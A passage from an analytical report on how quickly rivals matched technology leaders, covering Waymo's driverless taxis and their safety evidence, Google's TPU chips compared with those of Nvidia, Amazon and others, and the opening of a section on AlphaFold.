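On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets.

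Waymo had begun offering robotaxi rides on California's freeways only in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite those corrections and an earlier restriction. The DMV set no end date for the block, and Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return.

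The order doesn't change the lags in the table, which are measured from Waymo's 2015 ride and its 2020 opening in Phoenix. It would matter if freeway driving were the test of parity. Waymo has shown that its cars can carry passengers on freeways, but not that they can do so without repeatedly entering construction zones. A rival that started freeway rides now could match Waymo's October 2026 service and still fail California's current standard.

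### No agreed test of equal safety

No rival has reached the remaining end date from the opening section, parity on an independent test, because no such test exists. In the invented example, the hotel inspectors could check Alder's and Birch's robots on the same 100 rooms, but nobody has tested the robotaxi companies' cars on the same streets under the same conditions. Waymo and Apollo Go work mostly in different countries, and regulators differ over who may charge a fare and what companies must disclose. Opening first in a permissive city may reflect the city's rules more than the car's ability.

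Companies also produce most of the safety figures themselves and count different things. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Tesla reports no injuries in its 3.1 million driverless miles, but it counts only collisions in which its car made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone in the vehicle that hit the SUV went to hospital. Tesla also uses a different human benchmark, estimating that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or 2.9 per million miles.

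Even if Tesla had counted every injury crash, 3.1 million miles would be too few to show that it had matched Waymo's injury-crash rate. At that rate, a fleet would average about two injury crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-eight chance of none. Tesla would need roughly 4.5 million miles on comparable roads without an injury crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher than Waymo's. It has probably driven that far since October, but its published count of injuries still leaves out crashes in which another vehicle made the first contact.

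## Driverless taxis: why the demonstration was not enough

Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, rode around Palo Alto, California, in one of Google's cars. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close. Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020, and Tesla not until 2026. A good drive shows that a car can handle ordinary traffic. Before removing the driver, a taxi company also needs good evidence that the car can handle things that happen once in a million miles.

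### The work after the first good drive

Google's engineers reached their first goals quickly. About a dozen of them started in 2009 with a Prius, off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025). They aimed to drive 100,000 miles autonomously and to complete ten 100-mile routes without anyone intervening. Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* reports that they did both in about 18 months. Dolgov, one of the early engineers and now Waymo's co-chief executive, estimated in a 2026 talk that a working demonstration is at most 1 per cent of the work, according to Summify's automated summary, *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*.

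He can't have meant calendar time, since 18 months is about 9 per cent of the project's 17 years. The estimate is more plausible as a share of effort. A dozen people working for 18 months put in 18 person-years. If that was 1 per cent, the whole job would take 1,800 person-years, which 1,000 engineers would complete in less than two years. The demonstration's share may therefore be even smaller than 1 per cent.

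Karpathy and Dolgov both describe the remaining work in "nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. Karpathy says that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. Dolgov gave a harsher rule of thumb on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, saying that each further nine takes ten times as much work as the last.

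The two rules differ greatly on how much work a follower has left. Suppose a demonstration has one nine and a product needs five. On Karpathy's rule, the demonstration is a fifth of the work, and a rival with four nines has done 80 per cent of it. On Dolgov's rule, the demonstration is about a hundredth of 1 per cent of the work, and the rival with four nines has done only 10 per cent. Dolgov's own figure of 1 per cent would fit a product that needs just three nines. Neither man offered measurements, so the rules are experienced engineers' impressions and can't be used to work out how far behind a particular rival is.

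How reliable a taxi service needs to be depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo was giving about 500,000 rides a week in 2026. If 99.999 per cent of them went well, five would still go badly every week. That might be acceptable if the cars stopped at the wrong door, but not if they hit someone.

### How many miles it takes to show safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

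Suppose that a car is exactly that dangerous. If R is its chance of getting through one mile without a death, its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. To rule out with 95 per cent confidence that the car is as dangerous as this, testers need a clean record so long that such a car would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Here R is 0.9999999891, and n comes to about 275 million miles. A good shortcut is to divide three by the failure rate.

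In the early tests, the car completed ten 100-mile routes without help, a total of 1,000 miles. Even if no attempt had ever failed, by the same shortcut this would show only that the car needed help less than about once every 330 miles. Human drivers are involved in a death about once every 92 million miles.

The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formulas to three kinds of event. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

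| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to measure such a rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (6 years) |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (4 weeks) | 51 million (2 years) |

The figures in the last column are much larger because measuring a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events, and the cars have to keep driving until that many have happened.

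Waymo passed 275 million driverless miles in about July 2026, nearly 11 years after its first driverless ride. That distance alone doesn't prove that its cars are as safe as human drivers in deaths per mile. The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. The city streets where Waymo does most of its driving may also have fewer deaths per mile than American roads in general. Waymo would then need more miles to show that its cars meet the stricter benchmark.

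Rivals can't use Waymo's driving record to show that their own cars are safe. Each company has to collect its own miles, and a major change to its software or sensors makes the earlier miles less informative. A large fleet collects miles faster. Dolgov said in early 2026 that Waymo's 3,000 or so cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months. But a company can't responsibly put thousands of driverless cars on the road to find out whether they are safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before launch.

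Companies therefore rely on events that happen more often than deaths. Less than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers, but a real fleet will have some injuries and so need more miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. According to Kalra and Paddock, that was too few miles to compare the cars' injury or death rates with those of human drivers. Waymo has now driven enough miles to measure serious injuries, and claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes that cause them.

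These measures are limited because a car that avoids common crashes may not avoid the rare fatal ones. It could be excellent at avoiding rear-end collisions and still misread an unusual scene at high speed. RAND's other suggestions include simulators, scenario tests, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec. These methods reduce the road testing needed only if their results carry over to real roads, and building a simulator good enough for that is a large project in itself.

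### How Waymo's system works

Waymo outlined its system in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Rivals can learn from these posts how the parts fit together, but they don't get the code or the data.

Each car has cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures the shape of its surroundings with laser pulses. Cameras can read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and still works in fog and heavy rain. The software combines all three into one picture of the scene. Dolgov describes a car in San Francisco that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. He found in the data that lidar pulses had bounced under the bus and picked up faint movement from the person's feet.

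The car also carries a detailed map that Waymo prepares in advance and keeps updating. The software uses the map as another input, which leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

The driver model, which decides where the car should go, has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part processes the combined sensor data. The slow part is a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, and Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. It helps with unusual scenes, such as when a lane is clear but the car should avoid it because a vehicle is burning beside it. Another component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

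The most capable versions of these models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo first trains large "teacher" models and then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them.

Waymo does much of the training in a simulator where other cars react to what the simulated car does. Replaying a recorded drive is of limited use because the other cars repeat their recorded movements even when the simulated car does something different. Another model, the Critic, evaluates how well the car drove, and the driver model learns from those evaluations by trial and error.

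Waymo feeds data from the road back into training. The Critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, and the system generates better ways to handle each case, which the driver model learns from. Waymo then tests the new version in the simulator, where the Critic checks the fixes, and releases it once it passes a safety review.

Waymo builds the driver model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, a large general model of the driving world. Waymo presents the Critic as a separate check on the driver model, but if the foundation model misrepresents some kind of scene, the simulator may reproduce it wrongly and the Critic may miss the mistake. The error can then be found only in real driving, and corrections do not always work, as the freeway incidents of November 2026 showed.

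Data from driverless trips is probably the hardest thing for followers to copy. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace it, because people smooth over some of the situations a car would have to handle alone. If so, followers need driverless miles to improve their systems, but they need a good system before they can responsibly drive those miles. Waymo took about 15 years to drive its first 100 million driverless miles and about seven months to drive the next 100 million, according to Buteau. For much of those 15 years, it had no driverless cars in service.

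### Depots, staff, permits and money

A taxi service also needs premises and staff. Waymo's cars return to their depots by themselves, but people still clean them and plug them in. Remote staff help the cars, and Karpathy suspects they are more involved than riders realise, although he told Patel he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system. The company also needs permits, which a regulator can take away, as California did with Cruise's.

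These assets take much longer to build than to extend. Dolgov said that Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to having outside riders in four cities. In early 2026, it opened in four new cities on one day.

Building a driverless taxi service costs a great deal of money before it earns much. Miller says in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that the sensors and computers on a Waymo car may have cost more than $100,000 in 2019. At $100,000 a car, equipping 3,000 cars would cost $300 million, though Dolgov says the latest hardware costs a fraction of the previous generation's. An analyst quoted in *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) credits Waymo's position to Google's profits, which let it expand cautiously while other companies felt pressure to impress investors.

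Money can better explain why Waymo survived its slow years than why others fell behind. Apple had plenty of money but closed its car project in February 2024, having never tested a car on public roads without a safety driver. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis later that year. Both companies could have afforded to continue but decided that the likely return did not justify the cost.

### What Uber gained from Google's engineers

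Uber tried to speed up its work by hiring people who had already worked on self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's project, left in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that August. In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken about 14,000 confidential files and that Uber was using its trade secrets, chiefly in lidar. Uber denied the allegations. In a February 2018 settlement, Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information.

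Uber's case is close to a natural experiment on whether a follower mainly lacks know-how. The company brought in people who had helped build the leading system, and allegedly obtained some of its designs, but sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 without having launched a driverless service.

But Uber may have stopped too soon. It sold its self-driving unit four years and four months after buying Otto in August 2016. Waymo, which had kept most of its team and all of its files, opened its service to the public four years and two months after that purchase. A rival that knew everything Waymo knew in August 2016, and worked just as fast, would therefore have opened only two months before Uber sold. The new engineers did not enable Uber to overtake Waymo, but we can't tell from this case whether Uber would have been even slower without them.

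Other problems held Uber back too. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, and Uber stopped testing on public roads for months. It had already dismissed Levandowski, and the settlement restricted what it could use. Its main business was losing money, and in 2020 the pandemic cut demand for rides. A more reliable car might have avoided the crash, though, so that setback may have been partly technical.

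The know-how at issue may also have been the wrong kind. A good lidar design helps a car detect its surroundings, but Uber still had to develop the rest of the system and show that it was safe. The laser builders Collins studied could tell at once whether a laser worked, but a company whose car seems to work may still need years of testing.

### The case for a cheaper late start

Some developers think newer AI offers later entrants a shorter route. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands without separate hand-designed stages. Patel made a related argument to Karpathy, saying that much of the past decade's work had gone into basic perception and common sense, which today's general AI models provide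 from the start. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models provide without further work.

Waymo's own experience partly supports the argument. Its researchers took an existing vision-language model and trained it to output driving paths instead of text. Dolgov says the resulting model, EMMA, drives well in ordinary conditions and that something like it might be enough for driver assistance, but that it is "orders of magnitude" short of what driverless operation requires. Waymo has also replaced much of its earlier work. The system it launched in 2020 used many small models, and the next generation relied much more on large ones. A company starting today doesn't have to build the version that Waymo discarded. Dolgov accepts that new AI makes the early stages much faster, but says it does not remove the long work on rare cases.

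Tesla's argument depends as much on cheap hardware and data as on the design of its software. The company uses only cameras, reasoning that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for human vision. Miller estimates that in 2019 this approach added about $2,000 to the cost of a car. Tesla had also collected more than a billion miles of data from customers' cars, compared with about 10 million miles for Waymo. It expected cheap cars to bring in more data, which would improve the software and sell more cars. It also rejected detailed maps, and doing without them would save work in each new city. Karpathy, who made this case for Tesla in 2019, still calls its approach more scalable than Waymo's.

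The results came much later than Tesla promised. In 2019 Elon Musk, its chief executive, predicted more than a million cars with complete self-driving features by mid-2020. Miller also describes recurring trouble with glare, darkness and judging distance. In October 2024 American regulators began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

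Waymo calls the idea of improving driver assistance until it no longer needs a driver "a false summit". According to Meyer, Google itself started with a system of that kind and dropped it as unsafe. The claim also serves Waymo's interests. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour the company with the most testing and driving data.

Tesla has since shown that a company can get from driver assistance to a driverless service, and Dolgov does not say it is impossible. Tesla began fitting its cars with hardware intended for self-driving in 2016 but did not launch its driverless service until more than nine years later. Waymo took 11 years from the start of its project to its public opening. Tesla's route has not been much faster so far, though it may still prove much cheaper per car.

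The two approaches are also more alike than the argument suggests. Waymo trains its driver model end to end too, but adds explicit descriptions of objects and roads, the separate checking layer, maps and extra sensors. The dispute is about whether driverless cars need those additions. Waymo told Axios that visibility got much worse when it left out one or more types of sensor while training its models, but that result doesn't show how many more crashes the cars would have had.

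The most useful evidence would be injury-crash rates from a city where Waymo and Tesla both run driverless cars, such as Austin, with the same rules for what counts as a crash. If Tesla's rate matched Waymo's reported 0.67 per million miles, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take about 143 million miles. That would take more than five years at the pace of Tesla's driverless cars in October 2026, though its growing fleet should shorten the time. A bad record would show up much sooner. Over 5 million miles, a fleet that crashed as often as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have about 19 injury crashes, while a fleet with Waymo's rate would have three or four.

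Wayve and Waabi are better tests than Tesla of whether late entry has become cheaper. Tesla is hardly a late entrant, so its safety figures would not settle the question. If Wayve or Waabi opens a driverless service as safe as Waymo's was in 2020, after spending much less time and money than Waymo did, end-to-end learning will have made it easier to match the leader. The sensors, maps and safety checks the cars use will also matter, because a company could reach that point cheaply and still need most of the parts that Waymo considers essential.

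## Google's TPU chips and rivals' in-house chips

Engineers can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, so companies trying to match Google's TPU don't need years of testing, as driverless taxi companies do. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a processor with similar arithmetic units less than a year after Google announced the TPU. Amazon took more than nine years after Google's announcement to get its own chips training a leading language model on a large scale. The system around the chip was harder to match than the arithmetic, and rivals had less reason to build one because they could buy chips from Nvidia.

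### How the first TPU worked

In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google then designed, built and installed a custom chip in 15 months. The chip could only run trained models, a task called inference. For training, Google bought graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

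A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Fetching those numbers from memory can take much more energy than the arithmetic. The TPU reduces the fetching with a 256-by-256 grid of cells, 65,536 in all, each of which can multiply and add. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each tick of the clock. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the result to a running total from the cell above, and passes the new total to the cell below. Each total that leaves the bottom of the grid is the sum of 256 products, computed without sending intermediate results back to memory. Engineers call this design systolic, a term for the heart's contractions, because data moves through the grid in regular pulses.

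Each cell does two operations per tick, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second. The peak speed is therefore:

65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Google's programs usually ran well below that. The six in the 2017 paper averaged 21 trillion operations a second and ranged from 3 trillion to 86 trillion. In four of them, the grid spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

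The TPU was still much faster than the other chips in Google's data centres. Weighted by how much Google used each program, it was 29 times as fast as an Intel processor and 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU. It did 83 times as much work per watt as the Intel chip and 29 times as much as the K80, or 34 and 16 times as much when the host server's power is included. Its speed advantage over the K80 ranged from 60 times on one program to none on another. Strict time limits explained part of the advantage. When one program had to answer within 7 milliseconds, the K80 could reach only 37 per cent of its full output, while the TPU reached 80 per cent.

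These comparisons favour the TPU in some ways. The Intel chip ran the programs in a slower number format, and Jouppi and colleagues estimate that using 8-bit arithmetic on it might have cut the TPU's lead in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. By the time they published, Nvidia also had a newer GPU, the P40, with a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's, and a power rating of 250 watts against the TPU's 75. On paper, the TPU could therefore do about six and a half times as many operations per watt as the P40, which is a large lead but much smaller than 29 times.

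### Matrix units within a year

Google was using TPUs in 2015 but did not disclose them publicly until 18 May 2016. Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, claimed that the chip's efficiency was about seven years ahead of its time. Outsiders had little to check this against. They knew that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had used TPUs to beat the champion Lee Sedol that spring, but Ho (2016), in *Google’s Tensor Processing Unit*, noted that Google was withholding the chip's design. On 5 April 2017, Jouppi (2017), in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*, announced the release of the full study, which contained detailed measurements. A rival's lag is about 11 months longer if counted from the May 2016 announcement than from the study.

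NVIDIA (2017) launched its V100 GPU on 10 May 2017, less than a year after Google's announcement. The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores, which multiply four-by-four matrices and can together do 40,960 individual multiplications per clock cycle. TOP500 gives its peak as 120 trillion operations a second, above the first TPU's 92 trillion, so measured by peak speed, Google's seven-year lead lasted less than a year. The V100 also used more precise numbers, so it could train models as well as run them.

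Nvidia probably didn't copy the TPU. It launched the V100 about a year after Google announced the TPU and only five weeks after Google published the design. Google's engineers later wrote that a new AI supercomputer takes two or more years to design, build and deploy, so Nvidia had very likely started work on the V100 before the announcement.

The basic idea was also old. The 2017 paper cites work on systolic designs from 1980 and says that custom chips for neural networks went back at least 25 years. Microsoft installed reprogrammable chips in its data centres in 2015, the same year as the TPU, and could run neural networks on them with a systolic multiplier. These chips were similar to the TPU but did not match its performance. On image-recognition networks, they were 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary server, while the TPU was 40 to 70 times as fast as a somewhat better one.

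### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Other large buyers of AI chips took longer than Google to produce their own. The table compares each rival's step with Google's closest earlier step.

| Step | Google | Rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a chip with large matrix-multiplying capacity | May 2016 | Nvidia V100, May 2017 | 1 year |
| Announces an in-house AI chip | May 2016 | Amazon Inferentia, November 2018 | 2½ years |
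| | | Meta MTIA, May 2023 | 7 years |
| | | Microsoft Maia, November 2023 | 7½ years |
| Rents out an in-house chip for inference | Early 2018 | Amazon Inferentia, December 2019 | Nearly 2 years |
| Rents out an in-house chip for training | Early 2018 | Amazon Trainium, October 2022 | About 4½ years |
| Shows in-house chips training a leading language model | April 2022 | Amazon Trainium2, October 2025 | 3½ years |

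Amazon moved first among Google's rivals. Its cloud-computing business, AWS, announced the Inferentia chip for running models in November 2018 (AWS, 2018), and customers could use it a year later. According to TechRadar's *Amazon’s Inferentia chip looks to bring machine learning to all*, it could do up to 128 trillion operations a second, more than the first TPU. Amazon's cloud chief said it cost up to 40 per cent less per answer than an Nvidia alternative, as reported in ZDNet's *AWS announces EC2 instance based on custom-built Inferentia chip*.

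Amazon took longer to release a chip for training. Waters (2020), in *With Trainium Chip, AWS Lowers Cost Barrier to Machine Learning Training*, reported that the Trainium chip would come out in 2021. Amazon had only a preview ready that year and announced general availability in October 2022 (Amazon, 2022). By then Google had been renting out training chips for more than four years. The missed date suggests that Amazon was trying to build a training chip and found the work harder than it had expected.

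The second generation, Trainium2, became generally available in December 2024. Its first very large use was Project Rainier, a cluster of about half a million chips on which the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reported it in use on 29 October 2025. Google had shown a similar capability in April 2022 with PaLM, a language model trained on its fourth-generation chip, TPU v4. But Rainier has far more chips than a TPU v4 machine, so Amazon may have been able to match PaLM's training run before October 2025. Amazon therefore took at most 3½ years to match that run.

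The dates when Meta and Microsoft announced their chips are weaker evidence of when they matched Google. Meta designed its first chip to run recommendation models. Google had trained PaLM, a leading language model, on its TPUs, but neither Meta nor Microsoft presented such a model trained on its own chip when it announced the hardware.

### Connecting thousands of chips

Training a large model means splitting it across many chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow connections leave fast chips idle. Google built direct links into every TPU from 2017 and connected 256 chips into one machine, then 1,024, then 4,096. Nvidia's equivalent links joined only four to eight GPUs in the early years, and customers connected larger groups through a separate network.

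The British company Graphcore made a processor with a peak speed only 9 per cent below TPU v4's. In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) compared published results from MLPerf, a set of standard industry tests, and found that 256 TPUs nevertheless trained both a language model and an image classifier more than four times as fast as 256 Graphcore chips. Graphcore's largest entry had 256 chips, while Google had entered a machine with 4,096.

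Large machines almost always have a broken part. TPU v4 has one host computer for every four chips, so a job on 1,024 chips needs 256 hosts. If each host works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all 256 work at once only about 8 per cent of the time (0.99²⁵⁶), so a machine with fixed wiring could rarely run the job.

Google's solution was optical switching. Each rack holds 64 chips, and small mirrors direct the light that carries data between racks. Turning the mirrors changes which racks are connected, so Google can assemble a group from any working racks. A rack needs only 16 hosts, which are all working at once 85 per cent of the time, so on average about 54 of the 64 racks are usable. That is enough for three jobs of 16 racks each, which keep three-quarters of the machine busy. Google can also start using each rack as soon as it is installed. With the previous generation,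 it had to wait until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place.

The switches and other optical parts account for less than 5 per cent of the machine's cost, but they took Google years to develop. Jouppi and colleagues thank a team that kept improving the technology "after other organizations gave up". If that is right, some of the delay came from the difficulty of the work rather than a lack of interest. Secrecy may have added to the delay. Google was using TPU v4 by 2020 but did not describe the switches in this paper until 2023, so a rival that started from the paper was three years behind.

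It is less clear how much rivals lost by doing without an optically switched network. Google simulated a TPU v4 machine with a conventional network between small groups of chips. One common kind of data exchange took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but chips spend only part of their time exchanging data, and Google estimated that training as a whole might slow by as little as 10 per cent. The conventional network would also have been more expensive and less reliable. Rivals could still train on thousands of chips without optical switches, at some extra expense. The same round of MLPerf results that Google used included an entry with 4,216 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, slightly more chips than in the largest TPU machine.

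### The compiler and the models

A TPU depends heavily on its compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip. The compiler has to decide where to put each number and when to move it, and even Google took years to get this right. For the first 18 months, the original TPU needed all 24 megabytes of its main on-chip memory. Engineers then wrote a better program for allocating that memory, after which the largest of the six test applications needed only 14 megabytes.

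Google could also fit its models to its chips. One of its recommendation models left a specialised part of TPU v4 idle about a quarter of the time. An automated search rearranged the model so that the parts of the chip finished together, which made it more than 10 per cent faster. Jouppi and colleagues say that such a gain used to take a team of more than ten experts about half a year. In another test, the search found a way to divide GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, among 512 chips so that it trained 1.2 times as fast as it did with an expert's arrangement.

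A company that builds both chips and models can also predict, though imperfectly, what its next chip will need. Recurrent networks, an older design for language and speech, made up 29 per cent of the TPU's work in 2016 and 2 per cent in 2022. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, rose from zero to 57 per cent over the same period. A chip tailored to recurrent networks would have been nearly useless by the time it was ready. Google's engineers say they gave up some speed to keep the TPU flexible.

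Amazon says that its chip designers and Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily about current software and future Trainium chips. If that is accurate, it suggests that a rival chipmaker can learn some of what large models need from a customer, without building a leading model itself.

### Demand and supply

Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a hundred thousand of them. If the design cost $200 million, it would add $20,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000, but only $2,000 in a run of 100,000. An in-house chip therefore makes sense only for a company with a lot of work for it. Google had enough work from the start. In *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), a history published by Google, a Google engineer recalls expecting to build fewer than 10,000 of the first TPU and ending up with more than 100,000. By 2022, Google did over 90 per cent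 of its AI training on TPUs.

Google also pays less for its chips than Nvidia's customers do, because it buys TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company with a smaller profit margin than Nvidia's. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the seventh-generation TPU, called Ironwood, costs Google about 44 per cent less per chip to own and run than Nvidia's GB200. These savings come from contracts and volume as well as engineering, so a rival that copied the chip exactly could still pay more.

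Patel and colleagues say that Google's main bottleneck in late 2025 was getting the electrical power to run its chips, partly because signing a contract with a new data-centre supplier took up to three years. Google got around the delay by guaranteeing the rent of smaller companies that could move faster.

### Where Google stood in 2026

For most of the TPU's history, rivals could rent the chip but not buy it. Google began selling it in 2025. That October, Anthropic agreed to take a million Ironwood chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic is buying 400,000 of them through Broadcom for about $10 billion and renting the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion.

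Amazon says that Anthropic's Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, a number similar to the million TPUs Anthropic ordered from Google. The chips differ in speed, so similar counts don't mean equal computing power, and Amazon's chips were already in use while the TPUs were on order. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, so its orders are weaker evidence of the chips' quality than an unconnected buyer's would be.

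Google's individual chips have often trailed Nvidia's. According to Patel and colleagues, the fourth and fifth TPU generations had much lower peak speeds than Nvidia's best chips of the time. The sixth came close to Nvidia's H100 two years after it, and Ironwood came within about 10 per cent of the GB200 a year after Nvidia's chip. Google partly made up for this with the network connecting its chips. On MLPerf, TPU v4 trained a language model 1.15 times as fast as the A100 and an image classifier 1.67 times as fast, although the A100 had the higher peak speed. But Google made that comparison in its own paper and gave these ratios for only two of the five tests. Nvidia had also announced the A100's successor before the paper came out.

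Outside tests became available only in September 2026. In another SemiAnalysis article, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published what they call the first third-party results for running models on Ironwood. They ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Ironwood and on two recent Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and B300. At 100 tokens (word fragments) a second per user, a million tokens cost an estimated $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300.

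Ironwood did best at a slower setting, where it produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200. Almost all of that advantage came from price, since Ironwood handled only 5 per cent more tokens a second per chip (9,364 against 8,903). These figures imply that an hour on the B200 costs about 43 per cent more, based on SemiAnalysis's cost estimates. Google's engineers helped tune the software. At most other settings, the Nvidia chips were faster.

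Nvidia also kept the lead in two of its strongest configurations. Its GPUs can use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood doesn't support directly, though this lowers the quality of the answers somewhat. Nvidia's GB300 system, which can split the stages of producing an answer between different chips, gave about 30 per cent more performance per dollar at middling response times. Google does this internally, but its software for outside customers could not yet do it well. Ibarra and colleagues expect the eighth-generation TPU v8i, which supports 4-bit numbers, to compete with Nvidia's next system, Rubin, but their results cover only the seventh generation.

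Google itself has been slow to match Nvidia in software. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a programming framework that has long worked well on Nvidia chips. In early September 2026, Google's third attempt to connect TPUs to one popular PyTorch-based program for serving models was still in private testing. Customers such as Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler engineers, can write the missing parts themselves. Because smaller customers often can't, an Nvidia chip may be the better purchase for them even at a higher price.

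### Whether rivals needed to match the TPU

Companies that train models need computing power at a reasonable price, whoever makes the chip. For most of this period they could buy it from Nvidia, as Google did for its own training until it had a TPU that could do the job. The lack of an in-house chip at Meta or Microsoft is therefore not evidence that they couldn't make one. If their first chips took two or three years to develop, they began in 2020 or 2021, at least four years after Google's announcement, so for most of the seven-year lag they weren't building a chip.

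Buying from Nvidia explains Amazon's delays less well, because Amazon clearly wanted its own chips. It announced its first AI chip in 2018 and promised a training chip for 2021. Amazon took about four and a half years to follow Google in renting out training chips, and up to three and a half to follow PaLM. The Yale executives usually expected one to three years for a major unpatented product, so by that standard Amazon was slow to rent out training chips and may have been slow to follow PaLM. Some of the lag may still reflect a lack of urgency, since Amazon could rent Nvidia GPUs to customers while it developed its own chips.

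The TPU is a weaker example of slow imitation than Waymo because Google's rivals could buy chips from Nvidia, which was ahead of Google on many measures throughout. They could train very large models without owning anything like a TPU, whereas Waymo's rivals had no other supplier of driverless taxi services to buy from while they tried to catch up. For years, rivals lacked Google's combination of in-house chips, a network connecting thousands of them and enough computing work to use them fully. That combination mainly lowers costs, but the size of the saving is uncertain because Google doesn't publish what it pays.

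Rivals may also gain from the TPU without copying or using it. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30 per cent before installing any TPUs, because Nvidia offered investment to keep it as a customer. The figure depends on how SemiAnalysis values those investments. If it is even roughly right, a laboratory could close much of its cost gap with Google by negotiating, much faster than by designing a chip.

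## AlphaFold 2 and 3: attempts at reproduction and independent tests

AlphaFold gives clearer evidence about copying than driverless taxis or chips do, because its rivals could train on largely the same public data and run their programs on the same problems, and several published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Rivals had similar but less accurate programs within eight months of both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. They took at least a year and a half to match AlphaFold 2, and about two years to overtake AlphaFold 3 on one difficult kind of problem.

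### Protein structures and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so it matters to drug designers. Finding a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Scientists deposit the shapes they find in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that any developer can use to train a prediction program.

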